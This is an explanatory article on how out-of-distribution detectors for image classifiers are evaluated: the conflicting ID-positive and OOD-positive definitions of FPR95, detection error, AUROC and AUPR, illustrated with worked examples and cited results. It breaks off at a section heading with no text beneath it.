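# Evaluation metrics for out-of-distribution detection, and how results are averaged over test sets

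## What is being tested when a detector is tested?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that flags inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns one of its ten labels to any picture, even a chest X-ray, and the detector is meant to flag pictures that none of the labels fit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives medicine and driving as the usual reasons for wanting a detector. A diagnostic model without one will classify an unknown disease as a known one, and a driving system should hand control to a person when the scene is unlike its training data. Inputs that belong to the training classes and are the same kind of data as the training set are in-distribution (ID).

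Researchers have published dozens of detectors, mostly for image classifiers. They compare the detectors by error rates, summaries of those rates, and averages of the summaries over several test datasets. All of these numbers are based on the same small experiment, which starts with a single image.

### One image, one score, one threshold

CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs, only 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose someone trains a classifier on it and then feeds in a photograph of an apple, one of the unknown classes that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, use as examples in describing their widely used benchmark. The last layer of the network produces ten numbers, one per class, called logits. A function called softmax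 turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_10))

The ten probabilities always sum to one, and there is no eleventh class for "none of these". If the apple produces a logit of 4 for bird, 2 for frog and 0 for each of the other eight classes, the probabilities are 0.78 for bird, 0.11 for frog and a little over 0.01 for each of the rest, so the classifier labels the apple "bird".

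A detector reduces the network's response to one number, the OOD score. A higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), as a baseline. MSP uses only the top probability, and the score can be one minus that probability. The apple then scores 0.22, while a clear photograph of a dog, with a probability of 0.98 for dog, scores 0.02. The detector flags every input whose score is above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, it flags the apple but not the dog. At 0.3, it flags neither, and the apple is accepted as a bird.

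Only the order in which the score ranks the inputs matters, since any rescaling that keeps the order produces the same flags once the threshold moves with it. The score therefore does not have to be meaningful as a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. The direction of the scale is also a convention, and many papers use the opposite one. In *ImageNet-OOD*, for instance, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) call an image in-distribution when its score is at or above the threshold. Multiplying the score and the threshold by −1 converts them to the direction used above without changing any decision.

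### How the common detectors compute a score

Besides the logits and probabilities, a detector can read the network's features. These are the numbers in the layer just before the last one (512 of them in a typical small network), from which the last layer computes the logits. The detectors that recur in the literature on evaluation are these:

- MSP gives a high score when the classifier's top class probability is low.
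- Temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced as a cure for overconfident classifiers, divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax and then proceeds as MSP does.
- ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, adds to temperature scaling a tiny change in the pixels that pushes the top probability up, and can push it further for ID images than for OOD ones.
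- The Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, models each class as a Gaussian cloud of features and measures the distance from the input to the nearest cloud.
- Nearest neighbours (KNN), as Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, apply it, does without the Gaussian assumption and takes the distance to the k-th closest training image in feature space.
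- *ViM* (2022) turns the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data into an extra "virtual" class, and uses the probability of that class as the score.
- *GEN* uses a generalized entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes.
- ASH, from Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sets most of the numbers in a late layer to zero, adjusts the rest, and computes a score from the logits that result.

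Temperature scaling can change a detector's results even when the classifier's answers stay the same, because it lowers some images' top probabilities more than others. If every top probability fell by the same amount, lowering the threshold to match would leave the results unchanged. With T = 2, the apple's top probability falls from 0.78 to 0.41, and the answer is still "bird". For a second image, with logits of 4, 2.9 and, for the other eight classes, −4, the top probability falls only from 0.75 to 0.58. The apple therefore goes from being the less suspicious of the two images to being the more suspicious.

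### New classes and altered images

An image can differ from the training data in what it shows or in how it looks. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a photograph of an elephant is an example of semantic shift, because elephants are not among the ten classes and every available label is wrong. A blurred photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift, because it looks unlike the sharp training images but "dog" is still the right label. Yang and colleagues describe semantic shift as a case where the test and training classes do not overlap, and covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images that leaves the relation between an image and its correct label fixed.

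The standard benchmarks count only semantic shift as OOD. Zhang and colleagues still treat the blurry dog as an ID image, which a good classifier should label a dog. A sharp, ordinary cat that the classifier mistakes for a dog is also ID. Detecting such errors is a separate task, which Lu and colleagues list as misclassification detection.

Drawing the line by label is a choice, and a definition based on probability alone would draw it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also give a formal definition, under which a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls in regions where the ID distribution has practically none. Their example is a car, which is OOD for a dataset of animals. Read literally, the definition would also count pencil sketches of dogs as OOD if every training image were a photograph. In practice, however, their benchmark sorts test images by class name and treats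 images with that kind of style change as in-distribution.

Real test images often have both kinds of shift. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from street photographs, is a common OOD test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Its digits belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and they also look very different from photographs of animals and vehicles. When a detector gives such an image a high score, we can't tell from the score alone which difference raised it.

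### Why a test needs two datasets

Measuring how often a detector is right takes many ID and OOD images. ID images are easy to get because every benchmark dataset reserves a portion for testing. But nobody can draw a random sample of everything outside the ID classes, so the tester picks another dataset, with different classes, to supply the OOD images. One ID dataset tested against one OOD dataset is called a dataset pair, a term that goes back at least to the ODIN paper.

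The tester runs both datasets through the same classifier and detector, which gives two lists of scores. Each list forms a hill when plotted with the score on the horizontal axis and the share of images at each score on the vertical axis. The ID hill is further left, at lower scores, and the OOD hill is further right. They nearly always overlap, because some dogs are hard to recognise and some apples look like birds. The threshold is a vertical line on this plot. The detector wrongly flags the ID images to the right of the line and misses the OOD images to the left. Sun and colleagues print such a plot for CIFAR-10 against LSUN, a dataset of scenes, and shade the region of missed OOD images. Moving the line to the right reduces the number of wrongly flagged ID images but increases the number of missed OOD images, and when the hills overlap, no position of the line removes both errors.

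Each image therefore has one of four outcomes. The invented counts below are for a test with 9,000 ID images and 10,000 OOD images.

| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | 450 false alarms | 8,550 correct passes | false alarm rate 450 / 9,000 = 5% |
| OOD image | 6,000 detections | 4,000 misses | detection rate 6,000 / 10,000 = 60%; miss rate 4,000 / 10,000 = 40% |

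The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags, and the miss rate is the share that it does not flag, so these two rates sum to one. These terms are less ambiguous than "true positive" and "false positive", because some papers treat ID images as the positives and others treat OOD images as the positives. The same ambiguity affects FPR95, one of the field's standard error rates.

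Each rate is a count divided by the size of its own dataset, so doubling the number of OOD images leaves the false alarm rate unchanged and shifts the other two only by chance. Accuracy, however, depends on the ratio of ID to OOD images. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that when one kind of input is much more common than the other, always guessing the common kind gives high accuracy. With 9,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images, a detector that never flags anything is right 90% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%.

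In the ODIN paper, MSP's results vary widely with the pair of datasets. Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that the false alarm rate was 5%. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, MSP missed 34.7% of the images in a cropped version of TinyImageNet, a dataset of everyday objects, and 12.3% of images made of Gaussian noise. The noise was the easiest to detect of the seven OOD sets in the comparison. With the same network design trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, MSP missed 67.8% of the TinyImageNet images and 95.4% of the noise, which was now the hardest set to detect. A miss rate therefore applies only to a particular detector and classifier, tested on a particular pair of datasets, and noise is not an easy test in general.

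### The pattern set by the 2017 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2017 conference paper shaped this way of testing. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the paper coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". The survey adds that earlier work on detecting anomalies with deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data, and that re-using public datasets as OOD data made evaluation easier.

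Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well a detector could tell one whole dataset from another. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against SUN, which contains photographs of 397 kinds of scene, and against noise. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits against handwritten characters from other scripts, letters in printed typefaces, and black-and-white CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 classifier's top probability averaged a fairly high 72% on the SUN scenes, none of which belonged to a class it was trained on. This was lower than the usual value for CIFAR-10's own images, and the gap was large enough for MSP to mostly separate the two sets.

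In the same paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a pair by splitting one dataset by class. They trained a text classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts and used the other five as OOD. This keeps the source and style of the data constant, so that mainly the subject changes. They also asked later researchers to test on a variety of tasks, with text as well as images, but didn't think anyone needed to use their exact datasets.

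Later work kept the procedure and applied it mostly to images. Djurisic and colleagues describe the usual steps as training a model on the ID data, freezing it, feeding it OOD data, deriving a score from its output, and applying the metrics. They used the same OOD sets as earlier papers, with six for each CIFAR dataset and four for ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes.

*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), a paper about a new way of training classifiers, still follows this pattern. It tests CIFAR-10 models against CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with MSP as one of its two scores. Its results show that performance can also depend on the random starting point of training, not only on the choice of datasets. Under the ordinary training method, the runs differed only in that starting point, yet some produced classifiers that gave highly confident labels to SVHN's house numbers, which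 resemble none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

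## What does "FPR95" measure, and why does it have two meanings?

Moving a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so comparing two detectors at arbitrary thresholds is not very informative. Papers usually fix one of the two error rates at 5% and report the other as FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". The true positive rate is the share of positives that the detector labels positive, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly labels positive. FPR95 has two meanings because some papers treat the ID images as the positives and others the OOD images. This choice determines which error rate is fixed at 5% and which is reported.

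### The two formulas

Liang and colleagues treated ID images as the positives in the ODIN paper. A true positive is then an ID image that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an OOD image that it accepts. They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of the ID images, and reported the share of OOD images that it accepted too. With S for the OOD score and t for the threshold:

ID-positive FPR95 = P(S ≤ t) for OOD images, where t is set so that P(S ≤ t) = 0.95 for ID images

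ID-positive FPR95 is the miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. The detector in the previous section's invented table had a false alarm rate of exactly 5% and a miss rate of 40%, so its ID-positive FPR95 is 40%.

Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positives in OpenOOD v1.5. A true positive is now an OOD image that the detector flags, and a false positive is an ID image that it flags:

OOD-positive FPR95 = P(S > t) for ID images, where t is set so that P(S > t) = 0.95 for OOD images

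This is the false alarm rate at a detection rate of 95%. It can't be calculated from the same table, because at that threshold the detector catches only 60% of the OOD images. The tester would have to lower the threshold until the detector missed only 500 of the 10,000 OOD images, and then count the flagged ID images again.

Lower is better in both versions, and a detector that scores images at random gets 95% in both. Random scores have the same distribution for ID and OOD images, so a threshold that accepts or flags 95% of one group does the same to about 95% of the other. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, also reports about 0.95 for an uninformative detector. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, the best detector on a task with almonds had an FPR95 of 93.4% for rye flakes, which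 is hardly better than chance.

### How one detector can score both 43% and 90%

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ID images, and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 for OOD images. The OOD scores are higher on average, as they should be, but also twice as spread out.

In the ID-positive version, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is 1.645. This is 0.18 OOD standard deviations below the OOD mean, so 43% of OOD scores lie below it, and FPR95 is 43%. In the OOD-positive version, the threshold must leave only 5% of OOD scores below it, so it is 1.645 OOD standard deviations below the OOD mean, at 2 − 1.645 × 2 = −1.29. About 90% of ID scores lie above this threshold, so FPR95 is about 90%. The same classifier and detector, tested on the same images, therefore look mediocre under the first definition and close to useless under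 the second.

The gap arises because the OOD distribution has a wide left side, where OOD images score much like ID images. The OOD-positive version requires the detector to catch 95% of OOD images, including many that look familiar, so it also flags many ID images. In the ID-positive version, the familiar-looking OOD images add only a few misses to the total.

More generally, let the OOD scores have mean d and standard deviation s while the ID scores keep mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Then:

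ID-positive FPR95 = Φ((1.645 − d) / s)

OOD-positive FPR95 = Φ(1.645 × s − d)

When s = 1, both expressions become Φ(1.645 − d), which is 36% for d = 2. The two distributions are mirror images of each other, so cutting off the rightmost 5% of the ID scores gives the same false positive rate as cutting off the leftmost 5% of the OOD scores. If the scores are skewed, equal spread doesn't guarantee equal rates, because two identical skewed distributions aren't mirror images. The gap can also go the other way, as with d = 2 and s = 0.5, where the ID-positive rate is 24% and the OOD-positive rate is 12%.

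When OOD scores are narrowly spread, the ID-positive FPR95 can exceed the 95% of a random detector. The main results of Liang and colleagues include three cases above 95%, all for MSP with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and noise as the OOD dataset. One is the 95.4% from the previous section, which is barely above the random level. In the other two, MSP with a wide residual network missed 98.2% of uniform noise images and 99.2% of Gaussian noise images. Yet the AUROC, the chance that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image, was about 84% for both, well above the 50% of guessing. OOD scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25 would produce this pattern. A typical OOD image would score higher than 84% of ID images, but almost no OOD images would reach the threshold of 1.645. The ID-positive FPR95 would then be 99.5%, and the OOD-positive one would be 28%.

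The choice of definition can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) simulates scores for nine imaginary models, two of which have the same AUROC, 84.7%. When 95% of OOD images are detected, the first model raises false alarms on 60.8% of ID images and the second on 46.3%, so the second is better. When false alarms are held to 5% of ID images, the first misses 46.5% of OOD images and the second 80.1%, so the first is better.

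### Which data the threshold needs

A tester can set the ID-positive threshold before seeing any OOD images, by sorting the ID scores and cutting off the top 5%. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that, in practice, ID data alone are not enough to find the best trade-off between the two errors, but they are enough to hold false alarms at a chosen rate. The paper proves this for its own detector. It also notes that a poorer model of the ID data should lead to more misses but leaves the false alarm rate unchanged.

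The OOD-positive threshold is set on the OOD test set, so it changes with the test set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to this because a detector in use has only one threshold, chosen before its OOD inputs are known. They recommend setting the threshold on ID data, or on a separate OOD set, and then using it for every test set. They tested this with ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier. At a single threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ID images as OOD, the detector missed 4.3% of TinyImageNet, 11.4% of LSUN and 50.9% of SVHN. A threshold that balanced the two error rates on SVHN would have made both 18.5%, but choosing it requires SVHN images.

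The OOD-positive number is still useful where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, because it shows how many false alarms come with catching nearly every OOD input. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) defend the metric this way in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, and add that a strict threshold makes differences between strong detectors easier to see. The objection to the threshold matters less for this use, since the number describes what a detector could achieve rather than predicting how it will perform once installed.

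The two versions also respond differently to a small OOD test set. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark with 655 OOD images taken from ImageNet's own validation set, calculates the sampling error of the ID-positive version. Once the ID data have fixed the threshold, the measured FPR95 is the proportion of OOD images wrongly accepted. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of OOD images. With 655 images, the standard error is at most 1.95 percentage points and the 95% margin of error is under 3.9 points. As a check, the paper measured FPR95 on 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each dataset it compared. The standard deviation between subsets was 1.4 to 1.8 points, while the spread between datasets was 12.7 to 16.4 points.

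That calculation does not apply to the OOD-positive version, because a small OOD set makes the threshold uncertain. Only about 33 of 655 OOD images lie below the threshold. For the normal scores with means 0 and 2 and standard deviations 1 and 2, the usual large-sample approximation gives a standard error of about 2.9 points for the OOD-positive number, compared with 1.9 for the ID-positive one, even with unlimited ID data.

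### How both versions came into use

Neither meaning of FPR95 comes from the 2017 baseline paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which reported AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) but not FPR95. Later papers cite it for opposite conventions. Zhang and colleagues name it as a precedent for treating OOD as positive, while Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list it among the papers that treat ID as positive. The paper gives some support for both readings. Hendrycks and Gimpel call the ID examples positive and the OOD examples negative when they describe their image experiments, but they computed AUPR twice, once with each class as positive, because AUPR depends on that choice. The choice does not affect AUROC, their main metric.

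The ODIN paper then introduced its FPR at 95% TPR, with ID as the positive class. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues defined "FPRN" with OOD as positive. Their metric is the probability that an ID example raises a false alarm when the detector catches N% of the anomalies. They credited it to three earlier papers, none of which was the ODIN paper. The two papers report similar numbers for MSP on CIFAR-10, but the numbers measure different errors. The ODIN paper's 34.7%, from the previous section, is the share of OOD images missed, while the 34.9% from Hendrycks and colleagues is the share of ID images falsely flagged, averaged over several OOD sets.

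OpenOOD switched its positive class from ID to OOD between its 2022 paper and version 1.5, at least as its papers describe the metrics. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines AUROC and AUPR with ID as the positive class and lists FPR@95 beside them without a separate convention. Copying a figure from that paper into a table of version 1.5 results would therefore mix two quantities under one heading. The people involved overlap heavily, so the split isn't between rival groups. Yixuan Li, for example, co-wrote the ODIN paper and both OpenOOD papers.

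In 2023, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers treat ID as the positive class, others treat OOD as positive, and some never specify which. They pointed out that the FPR@95 in the 2022 OpenOOD benchmark and the one in the ViM paper are different metrics.

An earlier attempt to be careful had added another name. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, kept ID as the positive class but wanted the quantity that Hendrycks and colleagues had reported. With ID as positive, an ID image that the detector flags is a false negative, so they called the metric FNR@95 and explained the change of name. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also report an FNR95, but with OOD as positive, and theirs is the share of OOD images missed at 5% false alarms. The two names thus have four uses between them:

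| Name | Used by | Positive class | Threshold set so that | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR at 95% TPR | Liang and colleagues | ID | 95% of ID images pass | miss rate |
| FNR95 | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | OOD | 95% of ID images pass | miss rate |
| FPR95 | Hendrycks and colleagues | OOD | the detector flags 95% of OOD images | false alarm rate |
| FNR@95 | Tajwar and colleagues | ID | the detector flags 95% of OOD images | false alarm rate |

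### Papers and software in 2026

Despite the warning, papers from 2026 still use both versions. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* and *ICONIC-444* use the ID-positive one. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which works with graphs instead of images, defines FPR95 as the rate at which ID samples are misclassified as OOD, so it uses the OOD-positive one. *OOD-RL-Bench* does too, setting its threshold on the anomalous scores and counting the clean ones above it. It presents this as the metric commonly reported in OOD benchmarks and cites the ODIN and 2022 OpenOOD papers among its examples, although both have ID as the positive class. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (2026), a study of DNA methylation data, defines its metrics without naming the positive class, so the definitions don't show whether its FPR counts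 missed OOD samples or false alarms.

The choice of software matters because many researchers will call a library function instead of writing the formula themselves. The evaluation code of the detectors library labels ID inputs 1 and OOD inputs 0 before computing the false positive rate, which gives the ID-positive version. The documentation of probly states the opposite convention, in which OOD is the positive class and larger scores correspond to it. OOD is also the positive class in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, but the accompanying documentation refers users to the ODIN paper for more information, and that paper defines the metric as the miss rate, while the function returns the false alarm rate.

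To switch between versions in code, a programmer has to swap the labels and reverse the sign of the scores, as pytorch-ood does when it computes AUPR with ID as the positive class. If only the labels are swapped, the images scored as most suspicious count as the most normal. Switching is easier in the deel-ai library, where metric names combine any two of the four rates with a level from 1 to 99. OOD is positive by default, so "fpr95tpr" gives the false alarm rate at a 95% detection rate, and "fnr95tnr" gives the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate.

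### TNR95 and other levels

Some papers report TNR95, the true negative rate at a true positive rate of 95%. It is 100% minus the FPR95, so higher is better and a random detector gets 5%. According to Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, the paper that introduced the Mahalanobis detector uses it. Like FPR95, TNR95 has two meanings, depending on which class is positive. With ID as positive, it is the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate, and the FPR95 of 34.7% that the ODIN paper reports for MSP becomes a TNR95 of 65.3%. The DNA methylation study reports both FPR and TNR at 95% TPR, which is redundant, and treats a TNR of at least 0.90 as strong.

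The 95% is a convention too. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found some work at 80%, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 90% for their text datasets and 95% for images. *ICONIC-444* argues for 99% in safety-critical or resource-intensive settings, where every rejected ID sample is waste and every accepted OOD sample may be a contaminant or a foreign object. The level changes the result a great deal, as the detector from the worked example shows (ID scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, OOD scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 2):

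| True positive rate | ID-positive FPR | OOD-positive FPR | Random detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28% | 38% | 80% |
| 90% | 36% | 71% | 90% |
| 95% | 43% | 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 56% | 99.6% | 99% |

The two versions differ by ten points at a true positive rate of 80% and by almost fifty at 95%. As the required rate rises, the OOD-positive number depends more on the few OOD images that look most like ID ones. At 99%, that number is slightly worse than chance for this detector, although the detector's AUROC is 81%.

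### Detection error

Many of the same tables have a column called "detection error", which also has two definitions. Liang and colleagues take the average of the two error rates at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%:

detection error = 0.5 × (1 − TPR) + 0.5 × FPR = 2.5% + 0.5 × FPR95

For MSP's FPR of 34.7%, this gives 19.9%. Defined this way, the column adds no information beyond FPR95, since each can be calculated from the other. Its lowest possible value is 2.5%, which ODIN's table shows for several noise datasets where the FPR was 0.

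DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, present their metrics as the established ones and cite the ODIN paper, but their detection error is the smallest average of the two error rates over all possible thresholds. For MSP with a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against resized TinyImageNet images, they report an FPR95 of 41.0% and a detection error of 14.3%. ODIN's formula would turn the same FPR95 into a detection error of 23.0%. The minimum cannot exceed 50%, because a threshold that accepts every input gives an error of 50%, whereas ODIN's table contains errors of 51.6% and 52.1%. The minimum also doesn't depend on which class is treated as positive, since it weights the two errors equally. The DNA methylation study also defines its detection error as the minimum.

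Like the OOD-positive FPR95, the minimum error has the weakness that choosing its threshold requires OOD images. DeVries and Taylor call this the best case, and they also tested choosing the threshold with ID images that the classifier gets wrong instead of OOD images. For MSP on CIFAR-10, the error rose slightly, from 12.4% to 12.5% with the wide residual network and from 11.7% to 12.3% with VGG13.

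Both definitions weight the two error rates equally, as if half of all inputs were OOD. The actual share of wrong decisions, like accuracy, depends on the proportion of inputs that are OOD. In the worked example, the ID-positive threshold gives a detection error of 24%. If one input in ten were OOD, the detector would be wrong on 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 43%, or about 9% of inputs.

### What makes an FPR95 comparable

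No formula converts one version of FPR95 into the other, because the result depends on the shapes of both the ID and OOD score distributions. A reader who has only the published number therefore can't make up for a missing definition. The paper has to name the positive class or, better, avoid the term and write "share of OOD images accepted when 5% of ID images are flagged" or "share of ID images flagged when 95% of OOD images are flagged". It also has to state the level if it isn't 95% and, if it reports a detection error, which of the two definitions it used.

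A paper should specify whether the threshold comes from the ID test images, a held-out set or the OOD test images, and whether it stays the same across OOD datasets. With small test sets, the rule for choosing the threshold can also matter, because an exact 95% may not be attainable. For example, probly takes the first threshold at which the true positive rate is at least the target. Papers should also report the number of OOD images beside the result, so that readers can judge whether a two-point gap is more than chance.

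Reporting both versions would remove most of the difficulty with almost no extra work, since both are computed from the same two lists of scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that reporting only one can mislead, and give the example of an imaginary model that raised 46.3% false alarms but missed 80.1% of OOD images. Publishing the scores themselves would also let anyone recompute either number at any level.

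## What do summaries over all thresholds add?

FPR95 describes a detector at one threshold. Recording the error rates at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is a single number that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. Most papers report such an area, usually AUROC, and some give it priority. OpenOOD v1.5 (Zhang et al.), for example, reports AUROC in its main table, puts the other metrics in an online sheet, and chooses each detector's settings by the best AUROC on validation data.

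### From a handful of scores to AUROC

Suppose five ID images have OOD scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, and four OOD images have scores of 0.22, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70. The tester starts with a threshold above every score, so the detector flags nothing, and then lowers it past one score at a time.

| Threshold just below | ID flagged | OOD flagged | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Share of flagged images that are OOD |
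|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 20% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.40 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 20% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.30 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.22 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 40% | 100% | 67% |
| 0.10 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 60% | 100% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 44% |

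The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (vertical) against the false alarm rate (horizontal). Here it is a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right, with a step up for each OOD image and a step to the right for each ID image. AUROC is the area under the curve. Each step to the right adds a strip 0.2 wide, and the strips are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1 high, so the area is 0.85.

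Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to pair an ID image with an OOD image. The OOD image at 0.22 scores higher than three ID images, the one at 0.40 scores higher than four, and the other two score higher than all five. That makes 17 correctly ordered pairs out of 20, or 85%. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the general formula, in which a tie counts as half a correct pair:

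AUROC = P(S_OOD > S_ID) + ½ × P(S_OOD = S_ID)

A detector that scores at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, with 90% and above as excellent and below 60% as a fail.

Unlike FPR95, AUROC has the same value whether ID or OOD is the positive class. Switching the positive class from OOD to ID means reversing the sign of every score, which keeps correctly ordered pairs correctly ordered because S_OOD > S_ID is equivalent to −S_ID > −S_OOD. The switch reflects the ROC curve across the diagonal from top left to bottom right, so the area under it does not change. The OOD-positive curve gives both versions of FPR95. The ID-positive version is the vertical distance from the curve to the top of the plot at a false alarm rate of 5%, and the OOD-positive version is the false alarm rate at which the curve reaches a height of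 95%.

The area is also the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Half of that range lies above 50%, where hardly anyone would run a detector, so some researchers measure only the area at low false alarm rates.

When AUROC is close to 100%, small differences in it can hide large differences in error. Liang and colleagues compared ODIN with MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using cropped TinyImageNet images as the out-of-distribution set. ODIN cut the miss rate at 5% false alarms from 34.7% to 4.3%, while AUROC rose only from 95.3% to 99.1%. The improvement is easier to see in the share of wrongly ordered pairs, which fell from 4.7% to 0.9%.

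### Precision depends on the mix of images

The last column of the table is the precision, the share of the images labelled positive that really are positive. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. The precision-recall curve plots one against the other as the threshold moves, and AUPR is the area under it. Since precision depends on which class is positive, there are two versions:

- AUPR-Out treats OOD images as positive, so its precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD.
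- AUPR-In treats ID images as positive, so its precision is the share of accepted images that are ID.

A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at the score of each positive image. For AUPR-Out in the example, the precisions are 100%, 100%, 75% and 67%, which average to 85%. AUPR-In is 90%.

Both numbers change with the ratio of ID to OOD images, even if the detector and the kinds of image stay the same. In the following table, every ID image or every OOD image appears ten times with its score unchanged. Each number in brackets is what a random detector would get, which equals the share of positives in the test.

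| Test set | AUROC | AUPR-Out | AUPR-In |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ID, 4 OOD | 85% (50%) | 85% (44%) | 90% (56%) |
| 50 ID, 4 OOD | 85% (50%) | 60% (7%) | 99% (93%) |
| 5 ID, 40 OOD | 85% (50%) | 98% (89%) | 70% (11%) |

The effect is just as large in real results. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, with tweets as the OOD data. AUPR-In was 98%, but a random detector would have got 92%. AUPR-Out was only 41%, though this is more than five times the random level of 7.7%. The AUROC was 80%.

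In most benchmarks, the ratio of ID to OOD images depends on how many images each dataset happens to contain. The ImageNet benchmark of Zhang and colleagues tests 45,000 ID images against 49,000 OOD images from SSB-hard, but against only 5,879 from NINCO. A random detector would have an AUPR-Out of 52% on SSB-hard and 12% on NINCO, so a reader can't tell from the raw values which dataset is harder. *OOD-RL-Bench* avoids this problem by pairing every score from a faulty run with one from a clean run at the same time step, which keeps a random detector's AUPR-Out at about 50%.

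Hendrycks and Gimpel included AUPR because they thought AUROC less suitable when one class is much more common than the other. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (AUPRC is another abbreviation for AUPR), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that this advice is widespread but wrong, and that imbalance alone is no reason to prefer AUPR. In their view, the real difference between the metrics is which mistakes they penalise. They prove that AUROC equals one minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at each positive example's score in turn. AUPR averages the same rates but divides each by the share of all inputs that score above that threshold, so mistakes among the highest scores count most.

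In the small example, an ID image ranks directly above an OOD image in two places (0.50 above 0.40, and 0.30 above 0.22). Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 85% to 90%. Swapping the upper pair raises AUPR-Out from 85% to 92%, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 89%. AUPR-Out therefore suits someone who can follow up only the most suspicious inputs, provided the test has about the same share of OOD inputs as they expect in use.

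With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, a difference between AUPR-In and AUPR-Out comes from the shapes of the score distributions. Liang and colleagues report an AUPR-In of 90.2% and an AUPR-Out of 70.9% for MSP on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, with 10,000 images of Gaussian noise as the OOD set. In this case, also discussed in the previous section, MSP missed 99.2% of the noise at 5% false alarms, so the highest scores belonged almost entirely to ID images. AUPR-Out is lower because it gives those scores the most weight.

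### How AUROC and FPR95 can disagree

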